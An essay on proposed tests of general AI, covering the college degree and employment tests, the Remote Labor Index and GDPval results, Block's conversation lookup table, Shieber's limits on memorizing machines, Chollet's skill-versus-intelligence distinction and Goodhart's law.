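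These cases come close to the online version of the test, but they are reports of cheating rather than trials. We don't know how often the students stepped in, or what grades the agents earned on their own. Some instructors say they can easily recognize AI writing, but they can't count the work they fail to recognize. There seems to be no published trial in which an agent took a whole online course without help and received a grade, let alone a degree. Such a trial would be easy to run, and today's agents would probably pass many courses.

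Robbins, in *When AI can pass all online courses at all universities*, argues that AI can already earn a degree, and imagines Anthropic's model Claude doing it. Claude would take online courses with no live meetings and could finish all 40 in a year. Robbins advises it to major in a subject like mathematics or computer science and to avoid nursing, dance, social work and laboratory science. It might also have trouble with selective admissions and with professors who want to see a student develop. One reader, who teaches finance only in person and takes attendance, replied that Claude would fail their classes.

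Robbins's advice points to a weakness in Goertzel's test, which lets the candidate choose the degree. Some degrees require very little of what makes the test demanding. The Spokesman-Review's *Students are speeding through their online degrees in weeks, alarming educators* describes an online program at the University of Maine at Presque Isle with no class meetings or group discussions. Nearly 300 people earned bachelor's degrees through it in fall 2024, and more than a quarter of them finished all their courses in a single eight-week session. One philosophy class requires five short essays and a longer paper. An AI that graduated from this program would have taken classes the same way some humans do and earned its degree, so it would meet Goertzel's conditions as he worded them. A more convincing test would have to specify a degree with laboratories, group projects and in-person exams.

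### What examiners leave out

The computer scientist Ernest Davis objects to testing AI with human exams at all. In *The Limitations of Standardized Science Tests as Benchmarks for Artificial Intelligence Research* (2018), he argues that examiners test what people find difficult and leave out what "any fool knows". A question that everyone gets right doesn't help examiners tell students apart. If a share $p$ of students get a question right, the variance of their scores on it is $p(1-p)$, which is highest when half of them get it right and zero when all of them do.

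But a machine may lack knowledge that everyone has. Davis's examples include that you can't make a watermelon fit into a sandwich bag by folding it, and that a test tube will spill if you hold it upside down. He found that only eight of 75 questions from a practice SAT physics test drew on this kind of knowledge, mostly in minor ways.

Some questions reward a lack of common sense. A science test for fourth graders in New York gave the noon temperature on four successive Wednesdays as 42, 45, 48 and 51 degrees and asked for the next one. The expected answer was 54. Davis points out that weather doesn't follow such patterns, and that it is much easier to write a program that answers 54 than one that detects that the question is nonsense.

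Davis adds in *Using human skills taxonomies and tests as measures of artificial intelligence*, a later chapter for the OECD, that no test rewards anyone for answering "I don't know", although knowing when to say so is often important in real work. Goertzel's comments on his 2011 post include an example of Legg and Hutter's worry about IQ tests. He wrote that the programs that solved verbal analogies reasonably well had no other useful abilities.

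Today's language models can answer questions about folding watermelons, so Davis's examples are out of date. His argument still holds, because it is about what exams contain. A high score gives us no information about abilities the exam didn't test, and we can't assume a machine has those abilities just because a person with the same score would.

One reply is that a full degree tests much of what an exam leaves out. No examiner asks whether a test tube spills when you turn it over, but a chemistry student needs to know this to work in a laboratory. Students also have to find the right room, follow vague instructions and notice when a partner hasn't done their half of the project. Davis himself suggests replacing short-answer exams with tasks such as understanding textbooks, writing essays and guiding robots, and a degree could include all three.

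The way universities calculate grades weakens this reply. ChatGPT scored 64% on the Illinois projects but still got a B, because its homework and exam scores made up for it. An AI could therefore fail the parts of a degree that reveal the most about general intelligence and still graduate. To prevent this, the test would have to require a pass in every part.

### A student that has already read the textbooks

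A degree is good evidence that a person can learn, because most students arrive knowing little of what the courses teach. A language model, however, may have been trained on the textbooks, and perhaps on past exams, before it enrolls. If its training data included the exam questions themselves, a problem known as contamination, even a perfect score might show only memorization.

In the Illinois study, adding lecture notes to the retyped questions raised ChatGPT's scores by less than two percentage points on every type of work. Giving it the midterm solutions before the similar final exam made almost no difference. Many of its scores were already high, which left little room for improvement, but it had evidently learned most of the course material before the study. Robbins similarly concludes that the imaginary degree would show what Claude already knew and that it was good at pretending to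 be human.

Goertzel's later work suggests that such a degree would not satisfy him either. In *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023), he calls language models "closed-scope" AI. He thinks they can handle many kinds of tasks found on the internet, a broader range than any one person can, but can't apply what they have learned to very different situations. An undergraduate curriculum lies almost entirely within that range. If he is right, a model could earn a degree in nearly every subject and still lack general intelligence.

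A standard degree is a poor way to settle whether he is right about current models. It would be more informative to teach the AI a subject that its training data doesn't cover, using unpublished material, and to test it on the first and last days. A low score at the start and a high one at the end would show that it had learned something at university, which Goertzel's test assumed.

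## The employment test

Nils Nilsson also wanted machines that people could teach, but he proposed to judge them by paid work rather than coursework.

### Nilsson's proposal

In the 2005 AI Magazine article *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!*, Nilsson proposed the employment test as a replacement for the Turing test. Foresight Institute's *Robo Habilis* reprints the central passage. To pass, AI programs "must be able to perform the jobs ordinarily performed by humans". Researchers could measure progress by the fraction of these jobs that machines can do acceptably.

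Nilsson took his examples from America's Job Bank, which listed more than 1,500 jobs, according to the slides for his 2008 lecture, *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence & Cognitive Science*. His sample of 22 includes geographer, computer programmer, marriage and family counselor, roofer's helper, dishwasher and housekeeping cleaner. The last of these covers everything in the coffee test and more. He expected some colleagues to call the test far too difficult. He would reply by asking what they thought human-level AI meant, since humans do all of those things.

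The article first required programs to perform the jobs, but later required only that we be able to automate them. MIRI attributes this change partly to the fact that many of today's jobs will probably disappear, as the manufacture of buggy whips did. The change also makes sense because employers may keep human workers when machines cost more, the law requires a person or customers prefer one. OnLabor's *Why AI might not take your job just yet* recalls a forecast that automation would threaten many American jobs within "a decade or two", and points out that this didn't happen in the first decade. We can't tell from that alone whether the machines were incapable or the employers were slow.

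But the change also removes some of the best evidence. If a restaurant replaces its human dishwashers with robots and stays open, the robots can evidently wash dishes. A company's claim that its robots could do the job has to be tested in a trial, and somebody has to decide what counts as acceptable work.

In his MIRI post, Luke Muehlhauser suggested using a standard list of economically important jobs and a vocational exam for each, such as the written and driving exams for a US commercial driver's license. This would make the test much easier to run, but Davis's objection to human exams applies here too. For example, a driving examiner doesn't check whether an applicant can tell a child from a mailbox.

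The OECD's *AI and the Future of Skills, Volume 2* describes two small exploratory studies similar to the employment test, in which experts rated how well AI and robots could perform 13 tasks from six occupations. The ratings are a weak substitute for a trial because the machines did not attempt the tasks, and many of the tasks were of a kind that computer scientists don't know well.

### One machine per job

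Nilsson's 2005 article argues that researchers should pass his test by building general-purpose systems that can learn, and be taught, to do any of the thousands of jobs humans do, rather than a special machine for each job. He had held this view for at least a decade. In *Eye on the Prize*, Nilsson (1995) predicted programs of general competence, which he called "habile", that would use specialized programs as tools, much as people do. A habile bookkeeper would not need built-in tax software, because it could learn to use the software that human bookkeepers use.

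But the score does not depend on how the machines came to do the jobs. Suppose one company builds 1,500 machines, one for each job on the list, while another builds a single machine and teaches it all 1,500 jobs. Both companies score 100%. The difference appears only when someone invents a new job. The single machine can learn it, but the first company has to build another machine.

In his history of AI, Nilsson (2010) wrote that achieving human-level AI implies "(at least)" knowing how to build things that can do what we now pay humans to do. Under this wording, human-level AI would bring full automation within reach, but being able to automate every job wouldn't by itself show that someone had achieved human-level AI.

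An older challenge of Nilsson's comes closer to measuring what he wanted. In 1996 he asked for a robot that could run errands and do odd jobs in an ordinary office building. It would have to do any task that people might reasonably expect of a robot with its sensors and limbs, learning from instruction where necessary, and work for a year without going back to the factory for reprogramming. Nilsson thought its builders could not anticipate every task office workers would give it. The employment test would be much better evidence of general intelligence if it similarly required one system to learn every job from about as much training as a new employee gets.

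### How to count jobs

A "fraction of jobs" can mean several things. Suppose $a_i$ is 1 if a system can do job $i$ acceptably and 0 if it can't, and $w_i$ is the weight of that job. The score is then:

$$S = \frac{\sum_i w_i a_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

The jobs could be weighted equally, by the number of people in each job, or by those people's total earnings. The table below applies all three weightings to ten jobs from Nilsson's sample, in an economy of 1,000 workers. All the figures are invented.

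| Job | Workers | Total pay (millions of dollars) | Can the system do it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer programmer | 60 | 6.00 | Yes |
| Paralegal | 50 | 2.50 | Yes |
| Financial examiner | 10 | 0.80 | Yes |
| Geographer | 5 | 0.45 | Yes |
| Proofreader | 5 | 0.25 | Yes |
| Retail salesperson | 300 | 12.00 | No |
| Home health aide | 300 | 9.00 | No |
| Housekeeping cleaner | 130 | 3.90 | No |
| Security guard | 90 | 3.60 | No |
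| Dishwasher | 50 | 1.50 | No |

The system can do five of the ten jobs, so it scores 50% with equal weights. Those jobs employ only 130 of the 1,000 workers, so it scores 13% by workers. They account for $10 million of the $40 million in pay, so it scores 25% by wages. If the system then learned to wash dishes, its scores would rise to 60%, 18% and 29%. If it learned retail sales instead, they would rise to 60%, 43% and 55%.

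Real occupations differ even more in size. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) calculates from official US data for May 2024 that general and operations managers earn a total of about $477 billion a year, and private detectives about $2.4 billion. Equal weights would make these two occupations count the same.

The best of the three methods depends on what the score is for. Weighting by workers or wages makes sense for estimating how much of the economy AI could affect. But wages may fall once machines can do a job cheaply, which would reduce the job's weight just as machines became able to do it. Equal weights are probably better for judging generality, because a small occupation can require skills that no large one does. But the score then depends on how the list divides up the work. Splitting "computer programmer" into five kinds of programmer would raise this system's score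 from 50% to 64% without any change in what it can do.

### One person or all people?

No person can do most of the jobs on Nilsson's list. He defended the test by saying that humans do all of them, but this is true only of humans collectively. A geographer usually can't repair small engines, and nobody concludes that the geographer lacks general intelligence. The test therefore seems to set a higher standard for a machine than we set for any person.

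Muehlhauser conceded that his exams would be "a bit 'unfair'" for this reason, but argued that many unusually skilled people could pass all or nearly all of them if they spent a lifetime training each skill. An AGI would have a near-perfect memory, think faster and need no sleep, so it could presumably train itself in all the skills much sooner.

His reply works only if people have far more time than they do. Even at three months of training per job, 1,500 jobs would take 375 years. But people can learn almost any one of these jobs. If that is the standard, the fairest test would choose a few jobs at random and see whether the machine could learn them, without requiring that it could already do the rest.

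It still makes sense to test a machine on many different jobs. Doing one job well is a sign of wider ability in a person, but Deep Blue showed that the same isn't true of a machine. However, a machine that can do only 60% of the jobs shouldn't fail the test, because that is far more than any person can do.

Current measures differ in the same way. *A Definition of AGI* compares AI with one well-educated adult, while *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) compares it with the remote-work economy, which combines the skills of many specialists. An AI with a perfect score on the index would have a wider range of professional skills than any freelancer.

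### The Remote Labor Index

The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, is one of the closest things to a working employment test. It consists of 240 freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video animation, game development and data analysis. Most came from professionals on the freelance platform Upwork. Each project has a written brief, any files needed for the work and the finished product that a professional delivered. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200, and the longest took more than 100 hours.

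An AI agent gets the same brief and files. Three people then compare its work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the majority finds the agent's work at least as good. The team keeps 230 of the projects private so that they don't end up in training data.

Manus was the best of six agents in October 2025, with an automation rate of 2.5%, or six projects. Many of the failures were basic, such as corrupt files or an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight minutes. The successes were mostly in audio editing, image generation, writing and simple data visualization.

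Here too, the results depended on whether projects were counted equally or weighted by pay. Manus completed 2.5% of the projects but earned $1,720 of a possible $143,991, or 1.2%. Grok 4 completed slightly more projects than GPT-5 but earned less, $858 against $1,180.

Scores have risen quickly since then. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reached 16.1% about eight months later. Claude Opus 4.8 reached 8.3% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 6.3%. The team evaluated Fable 5 on only 218 of the 240 projects before the US government restricted access to the model. Even if Fable 5 had failed the other 22, it would have scored 14.6%.

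Human judges are expensive, so the team also tried AI judges. These ranked the models in the right order but scored them far too high, giving GPT-5.5 almost three times the score it deserved. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a building, but its 3D model of the building was flawed. To notice the flaws, a judge has to open the 3D model in the right software and inspect it, which AI agents still do badly.

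### GDPval

OpenAI's GDPval starts from occupations rather than freelance projects, so it looks more like Nilsson's list. Patwardhan and colleagues took the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US gross domestic product. From each they chose the mainly digital occupations with the highest total pay, 44 in all. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. The tasks take an expert about seven hours on average.

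Other experts in the same occupation compare the AI's work with a human expert's without being told which is which, although a model's style sometimes reveals which work is the AI's. In October 2025, on a subset of 220 tasks, they judged that the work of the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the human's 47.6% of the time. That model is now more than a year old, and OpenAI's models had been improving steadily on the test, so current models would probably do considerably better.

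In the same month, the best AI tested matched professionals on nearly half of the tasks in GDPval but only one in forty in the Remote Labor Index. The two studies used different models, but this can't explain much of the gap, since GPT-5 was among the stronger models on GDPval and completed only 1.7% of the Remote Labor Index. The tasks were also very different. The Remote Labor Index's freelance projects took people about four times as long on average, and many involved 3D design, animation or video, while GDPval's tasks more often involve documents, spreadsheets and slides. A score on an employment test may therefore depend more on which tasks its designers choose than on how they weight them.

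### More than a list of tasks

Both measures cover tasks or projects, but Nilsson asked about jobs. People with jobs have to work out what needs doing, remember what they agreed last month, deal with colleagues and notice when an instruction makes no sense. An AI that could do 90% of the tasks in every occupation might still be unable to do any job without help, because somebody would have to do the other 10%.

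GDPval gives the AI all the background it needs in the prompt. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that people at work often have to find this background themselves, and models did worse when the prompts included less of it. GDPval also leaves out work that involves communicating with other people or depends heavily on unwritten knowledge. The Remote Labor Index excludes projects that require talking to the client or working in a team, so Mazeika and colleagues caution that an AI with a perfect score might still do worse than people at other remote work.

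Nursing shows how much of a job a set of test tasks can leave out. GDPval counts an occupation as digital if at least 60% of its work is digital, weighting each task by its importance, relevance and frequency. Registered nurses met this standard when an AI model classified their tasks. But the benchmark tests only what a nurse can do at a computer, so a model could win every nursing comparison without being able to change a dressing.

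The roboticist Rodney Brooks has proposed judging an AI in a role closer to a whole job. His example is a planner organizing a dialysis ward. The planner would decide on the layout, the machines, the staff's skills and the flow of work, and also try to make the visit pleasant for patients. This work would be hard to split into separate tasks, because a change in the layout affects the staffing, and both affect the patients.

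Epoch AI has tested AI models on its own employees' work, including graphic design and planning research projects. The models had to gather context and use tools as the staff do. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) found that the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met about 65% of the requirements on average. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models in a later round, including those two, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. This is one small employer, but the result fits the objection. A model that meets two-thirds of the requirements may save an employee a lot of time, but a person who regularly delivered only two-thirds of each assignment would probably lose the job.

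Both benchmarks also leave out work that people can't do from a desk. Fourteen of the 22 jobs in Nilsson's sample, or about 64%, require someone to be there in person for much of the work:

- Nine are mainly physical or require a presence on site: housekeeping cleaner, roofer's helper, farm worker, dishwasher, home health aide, small engine repairer, machine assembler, security guard and hand packer.
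- Five involve serving or supervising people in a particular place: receptionist, library assistant, lodging manager, tour guide and retail salesperson.

This count is rough, and someone could reasonably classify a job or two differently. A hotel might use a remote receptionist, for example. The marriage counselor could work by video, but the benchmarks would still not test the conversations that make up most of the job. We would therefore learn little about how a system would perform in roughly two-thirds of the sampled jobs, even from a perfect score on both benchmarks.

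### Jobs change once machines do part of them

"Dishwasher" was already a partly automated job when Nilsson put it on his list. In many restaurants a machine does the washing, and the person scrapes, loads, unloads and deals with whatever the machine can't clean. Davis points out that a new technology often transforms a whole process instead of doing what people did before. The remaining people do the parts that machines can't do, or can't do cheaply enough.

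This makes Nilsson's fraction hard to interpret over time. If researchers update the list every year, it will include only jobs that employers still need people for, and the score could stay low even as machines do more of the world's work. If they keep the 2005 list, the score can rise, but machines may eventually earn points for work that nobody wants done. Nilsson counts what machines can do rather than what has actually been automated, which favors a fixed list because a machine can get credit for a job that has disappeared.

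New jobs are a better test of whether a system is general. Mazeika and colleagues point out that the electronic calculator replaced people who did arithmetic for a living, but it could not do the jobs they took next. They argue that an AI that automated all current remote work "without overfitting" would probably be able to do new jobs as they arose. Overfitting means learning the particular tasks in a test rather than the skill behind them. Their argument is plausible, but only new work, not a high score on current work, can show that an AI has not overfitted.

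### Suleyman's million-dollar test

Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, proposed an economic test with no list of jobs in *My new Turing test would see if AI can make $1 million* (2023). He would give an AI $100,000 and ask it to make $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months. The AI would have to find a product, have it made, and sell it, with very little human oversight.

This test avoids several of the difficulties with Nilsson's. The AI has to decide what needs doing, and customers judge whether its work is acceptable when they choose whether to buy. But very few people could turn $100,000 into $1 million in a few months, so we would learn almost nothing from an AI's failure. The test might also become harder as AI improves, since a good AI would have to compete with other good AIs for the same customers.

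Suleyman called the systems he had in mind "artificial capable intelligence" and did not claim that passing would show general intelligence. But he wrote that passing would mean AIs could directly achieve aims of any kind for any person or organization, and could help win elections and run infrastructure. A successful online shop is not enough evidence for that. Some shops succeed because they happen to sell the right product at the right time, and if a thousand AI agents each opened one, a few might make a fortune by luck.

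Nobody appears to have published a trial of the full test. A useful trial would need to include many attempts with different products and count the shops that went bankrupt.

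## Why a narrow system can pass any fixed test

The coffee, college and employment tests differ greatly in difficulty, but all three are fixed, because a builder can find out beforehand what kind of work the machine will face, even if nobody knows which kitchen or essay question will come up. Critics who say that a narrow system can pass any fixed test may mean that such a system is possible in principle, that engineers could really build one, or that people will tend to build one once the test matters. Proving only the first claim gives no reason to worry, because a system that is possible in principle could still be too large to fit in the universe.

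### Storing the answers

Suppose a test consists of 3,000 multiple-choice questions with four options each, always in the same order. Each answer takes two bits, since two bits have four possible values. The answers to the whole test take 6,000 bits, or 750 bytes, about as much as 130 words of English text. A program that prints them one after another scores 100% without reading the questions. Such a program is a lookup table, which stores an answer for each possible input instead of working it out.

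If the examiners shuffle the questions, the program has to recognize each one. Its builder can compute a 64-bit fingerprint from the letters of each question and store it next to the answer. The table grows to 198,000 bits, or about 25 kilobytes, which is still tiny. Rewording a question would change its fingerprint and leave the program without an answer. The builder might therefore store ten versions of each question, for about 250 kilobytes, but the program would still have no answer if the examiners wrote an eleventh.

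So for any test with a finite list of known questions, there exists a narrow system that passes. The difficulty of the questions makes no difference, because the answer to a four-option question takes two bits to store, whether the question is about the capital of France or is one that only a handful of physicists could work out.

McPherson (2021), in *The case for psychometric artificial general intelligence*, also criticizes practical tests such as making coffee. General intelligence includes adapting to unforeseen surroundings, and success at one task chosen in advance can't show that ability. McPherson criticizes Nilsson's employment test for the same reason, but this is less fair because that test covers more than a thousand jobs.

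### A table that holds a conversation

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that stores conversations, even though they seem much harder to store because they have no list of questions. Claude Shannon and John McCarthy had sketched the same idea in 1956, but Block worked it out in detail.

People can type only so much in an hour, so the number of possible hour-long conversations is finite. Block imagines a large team of programmers who store one sensible reply to every opening message a judge might send. Under each reply, they list every message the judge might send next, with one reply to each, and so on until the hour is up. To keep the replies consistent, they might always write what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. During the test, the machine follows the branch that matches the judge's messages and prints the stored replies.

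This machine would respond sensibly to anything the judge typed, but Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers thought of every reply before the conversation began.

The trouble is its size. If the judge can choose among $b$ sensible messages at each of $n$ turns, the number of stored replies is:

$$N = b + b^2 + \dots + b^n$$

With 1,000 possible messages at each of 20 turns, the table needs $1{,}000^{20}$, or $10^{60}$, replies for the last turn alone. The earlier turns together add about 0.1%. Even if each reply fitted on a single atom, the table would use up the atoms of several billion Earths.

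Block considers an hour's conversation made up of 100 sentences of 20 words each. If there are $10^{15}$ meaningful sentences of that length, there are $10^{1500}$ possible conversations. His branching version stores only one reply to each of the judge's 50 sentences, so it needs fewer entries, but still about $10^{750}$.

None of this refutes Block, who says his machine only has to be logically possible. He was attacking a definition of intelligence as the capacity to respond sensibly to whatever anyone types, and one imaginary counterexample is enough to refute a definition. But people who use a test to confirm artificial general intelligence want to know about a machine that somebody has built, and nobody can build Block's.

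Block extends the idea to robots, because a robot's sensors have limited resolution and can deliver only a finite number of signals in a given time. A table for the coffee test is therefore also possible, but it would be no easier to build. Even a crude camera with 1,000 black-or-white dots can produce about $10^{301}$ pictures, and the robot would need a stored response to every sequence of them.

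### What computer science rules out

In *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (2007), the computer scientist Stuart Shieber concedes that Block is right in principle. He proposes to save the Turing test by also requiring that the machine be able to respond sensibly without storage that grows exponentially with the length of the conversation. Block's table fails this requirement because every extra turn makes it 1,000 times larger, whereas people can answer one more question without a larger brain. Scott Aaronson's *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) likewise distinguishes between whether the table works, which it does, and whether the resources it needs grow exponentially, which they also do.

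How long could a table last? Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines*, gives a formula:

$$t = \frac{\log_2(\alpha r^3)}{\beta}$$

Here $t$ is the longest conversation the table can cover, in seconds, $r$ is the radius of the machine, $\alpha$ reflects how densely it stores information, and $\beta$ is the rate at which speech carries information. At 200 words a minute and five bits a word, $\beta$ is about 17 bits per second, so each extra second of conversation makes the table roughly 100,000 times larger.

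Shieber first imagines the machine filling the universe and storing one bit in every Planck volume, a unit vastly smaller than an atom. It would run out of replies after 37 seconds, and making its radius ten times larger would add only 0.6 seconds. The replies must also reach the judge in time, and because no signal travels faster than light, the limit falls to about 27 seconds. A machine one mile in radius, with a more realistic terabit in each cubic centimeter, would last less than six seconds.

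These figures assume that the judge might say anything. Real judges are more predictable, and many begin with a greeting, so a table of common remarks could last longer. To counter this, Shieber's 2007 article suggests drawing the inputs at random from the whole range of possibilities. If a machine can handle less than half of that range, the probability that it handles more than three-quarters of $k$ random inputs is below $e^{-k/16}$. That is about 1 in 500 for 100 inputs and 1 in $10^{27}$ for 1,000.

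The calculation works only if the builder can't predict which inputs the judge will draw. If the questions are public, a machine can be built to answer all of them and nothing else, and no statistical analysis of its answers to them can distinguish it from a machine that can answer other questions too.

Block argued that anyone who adds a condition about storage has accepted his view that behavior alone doesn't settle whether something is intelligent, because the condition concerns the machine's inner workings. Shieber replies that nobody has to look inside the machine, because the laws of physics prevent a lookup table from getting through a long and unpredictable conversation. This seems right, and it is enough for a practical examiner.

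But a program that isn't a lookup table may still be narrow. With about 38 legal moves at each of some 84 turns, chess allows more than $10^{132}$ different games. Deep Blue couldn't have stored a reply to every position, so it calculated its moves, yet it could do nothing but play chess. Shieber claims to have defeated Block's objection to the Turing test, but he allows that a different objection might succeed.

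### How builders supply the knowledge

Storing every reply separately is a wasteful way to put a builder's knowledge into a machine, because one rule can cover many inputs. Block describes Joseph Weizenbaum's 1960s program that imitated a psychiatrist, one version of which took only 200 lines of code. It looked for key words, so any sentence containing "father" might get the response "What else comes to mind when you think of your father?" Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it privately. Block suggests that a modest table of stored replies combined with such tricks might do as well in a Turing test as most people.

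A puzzle in Roitblat (2025), in *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*, shows how different the routes to one correct answer can be. Take a checkerboard and cut off two diagonally opposite corners, which leaves 62 squares. Can 31 dominoes cover it, if each domino covers two adjacent squares? The answer is no, and a program could get there in several ways:

- It could have the answer stored, which takes one bit.
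- It could try every arrangement of the dominoes. A complete board has more than 12 million, so this is hopeless for a person but not for a computer.
- It could notice that every domino covers one black square and one red one. The missing corners were the same color, so the remaining squares can't pair up.

Only the last method carries over easily to a board of any size and to many other tiling problems. An examiner who sees only the answer "no" can't tell which method the program used.

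Roitblat calls it a logical fallacy to infer general intelligence from a correct answer. Strictly speaking it is, but scientists often infer causes from effects by ruling out other possible causes. The harder a test is to pass without general intelligence, the stronger the evidence that a system that passes has it.

The AI researcher François Chollet gives the best general account of this in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He distinguishes skill, which is how well a system does a task, from intelligence, which is how efficiently it acquires new skills. Suppose two systems start with the same built-in knowledge and reach the same score at an unfamiliar game, one after ten practice games and the other after 10,000. They are equally skilled at the game, but the first is more intelligent in Chollet's sense, and a test that measures only the final score can't detect that difference.

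Chollet argues that builders can give a system as much skill as they like without making it any better at learning. One way is to build in knowledge. An engineer can study one kind of IQ-test puzzle, work out the solution and write it as a program, but the program can't work out solutions to countless other puzzles as the engineer could. Another way is to add training data. Chollet describes a table that stores a good action for each of many situations and responds to a new situation with the action stored for the most similar one. The table can handle small differences, and adding examples doesn't improve that ability. With enough examples, though, it could master any video game, because a computer can generate unlimited game situations.

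OpenAI's program for the video game Dota 2 beat top players after 45,000 years of practice, but it could handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters. Within days of its public release, ordinary players found ways to beat it reliably.

Chollet thought the deep learning models of 2019 were much like his table. Today's language models can do much that such a table could not, but his argument doesn't depend on the comparison. He concludes that skill at one task demonstrates intelligence only if the task is to learn a wide range of new skills.

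The amount of data needed to acquire a skill varies enormously, however. If kitchens differed in only six ways, with ten possibilities for each, there would be a million combinations, and a lookup table would need an example reasonably close to each of them. If they differed in twelve ways, there would be a trillion. Chollet mentions evidence that 30 million examples were not enough to teach a model to drive by imitation. So a builder can't always achieve the skill with data alone, and may have to make the task easier.

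Google's driverless cars relied on precise, ready-made road maps, which Luke Muehlhauser counted among their "cheats" in his MIRI post. A driver in an unfamiliar town has to work out where the lanes run while watching the traffic, but people have already surveyed the lanes for a car with a map, so its software can mainly track what moves. Muehlhauser admits that he might not have thought of this approach in the 1960s. People often judge that a task demands general intelligence only because they can't think of another way to do it.

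Roitblat describes how a programmer named Kharagorgiev simplified a test of abstraction called the Bongard problem. In the original test, a person looks at two groups of six drawings and identifies a feature shared by all the drawings in one group and missing from those in the other. That feature could be almost anything. Kharagorgiev reduced this to choosing which of two drawings belonged in the left-hand group. After he trained a neural network on a million images made from 24 basic shapes, it did a passable job on the simplified test. Roitblat attributes most of the intelligence in this system to Kharagorgiev.

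Getting help shows a lack of general intelligence only if the learner can't handle a new task that nobody has prepared them for. Children, for example, get their problems, textbooks and corrections from other people. Roitblat therefore goes too far in concluding from such cases that today's models lack general intelligence because people still choose their problems, data and training methods.

### A test whose author beat it

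Matej Šprogar, who designed such a test himself, gives the clearest admission that builders can make a narrow system pass a fixed test. His *Foundational Requirements for Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) presents twelve tests, together called AGITB. The system receives a stream of ten-bit signals and tries to predict the next one, starting without any knowledge of what the signals mean. Šprogar thinks that any general intelligence must satisfy the twelve requirements behind the tests, such as learning patterns of different lengths and recognizing a familiar sequence with an error in it.

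He tried to exclude simple solutions. A system must pass all twelve tests, including nine that use random inputs and each require 5,000 successes in 5,000 trials. Most tasks involve sequences of seven signals, and even under his strictest rule there are about 420 trillion possible sequences, far too many for a lookup table of ordinary size.

He then tried to break the tests himself. One checks whether a system can learn a rule from examples and apply it to a pattern it has never seen. The rule is that the pattern moves one place to the right at each step. A builder who knows the rule can put it into the system from the start. AGITB forbids built-in knowledge, but it can check for this only by comparing fresh copies of the system with each other, which would miss the rule because every copy contains it.

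Šprogar's own solution was less blatant. He combined a small neural network, statistics about which bits follow which, a switch between the two, and a preference for explaining changes as the shortest possible shift. Each part might belong in a genuine learning system, and none referred to a particular test. But he kept adjusting the settings after failures until the system passed all twelve tests. He says it is "not intelligent in any meaningful sense".

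Šprogar could make the tests harder to exploit by keeping parts of them secret, but he chooses not to and accepts the risk because he wants other researchers to understand and reuse them. A pass is meaningful only if the system's builders didn't know the tests, though a failure is informative even if they did. He knows of no system that has passed without its builders knowing the tests.

This is strong evidence, since a test's author has every reason to defend it, but it concerns a very small test that he could rerun as often as he liked. A team can't repeat a four-year degree every time it changes a setting, and preparing separately for 1,500 jobs might cost more than building one machine that learns. There is therefore good evidence that engineers could build a narrow system to pass a small test that they can study and retake, but the same claim about a test as broad as the employment test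 is still a guess. A collection of programs that covered all 1,500 jobs might also no longer count as narrow.

### Goodhart's law

Even when a narrow solution is practical, someone needs a reason to build it. In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that the statistical relationships central banks relied on tended to break down once the banks used them to control the economy. Goodhart's law is now a general warning that a measure becomes less reliable when people make it their target.

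People usually have several ways to raise a measure, and a reward makes them look for the quickest. Suppose an AI system needs 60 points to pass a test. Work on its general abilities adds two points a month and also improves it at everything else, while preparation for the test adds ten points a month and improves nothing else. The system would pass after 30 months of general work or six months of test preparation. While nobody cares about the test, teams work on general abilities for their own reasons, and a higher score indicates a better system. Once a pass brings fame or funding, a team that chooses general work will probably lose to one that prepares for the test, so a high score mainly indicates good preparation.

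A narrow system can pass a fixed test without anyone being dishonest. Chollet points out that the search for a solution tends to take every available shortcut, whether people do it or a computer adjusts a model's settings to reduce its errors. The winning models on Kaggle, a website that hosts machine learning competitions, are often too specialized to use on the real problem behind the contest.

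A famous test also attracts many attempts. If 100 teams each build a narrow system with a 2% chance of passing, and their chances are independent, the probability that at least one passes is about 87%. People would hear about a success but might never hear about the failures. We should therefore be more suspicious of the first pass on a well-known test than of a pass by a system whose builders had never heard of the test.

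Goodhart's law describes a tendency, and its strength depends on how much less effort it takes to prepare for the test than to improve the system generally. If a month of preparation for the test added only two points, a team would gain nothing by choosing it over general improvement. The coffee test's designers relied on this when they argued that hand-coding would take more effort than building a robot that learns. The law also does no harm when the test measures exactly what people want. A restaurant that buys a dishwashing robot wants clean dishes and doesn't need the robot to do anything else.

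### Tricky cognitive synergy

Ben Goertzel and Jared Wigmore proposed another reason to expect narrow systems to pass first, which would apply even if every team were trying to build a general one. They start from what they call cognitive synergy, the idea that general intelligence depends on several components working closely together. Their example has ten components, perhaps including different kinds of memory, each with its own way of learning. A system with all ten has human-level intelligence, one with eight is badly impaired, and one with six or seven can hardly do anything.

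They don't give a mathematical model, but a simple one shows how this could happen. Suppose there are ten components, and each possible group of five supports one useful ability that needs all five. A system with all ten components would have 252 abilities. One with eight would have 56, or about 22% of them, and one with six would have 6, or about 2%.

The "tricky" part is Goertzel and Wigmore's further assumption that, for any given task, a program much simpler than six of the ten components can do the task better than those six. This might be because a component that has to work with nine others is harder to build than one that works alone. They say this matches their experience with OpenCog, Goertzel's project to build a general system. A simpler program could also do better than eight of the components, if the missing two were important enough.

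If they are right, any test of partial progress will favor the wrong system. A team most of the way to general intelligence will lose to a team with a simple special-purpose program until its own system is nearly complete. Funders who judge by results will support the special-purpose program.

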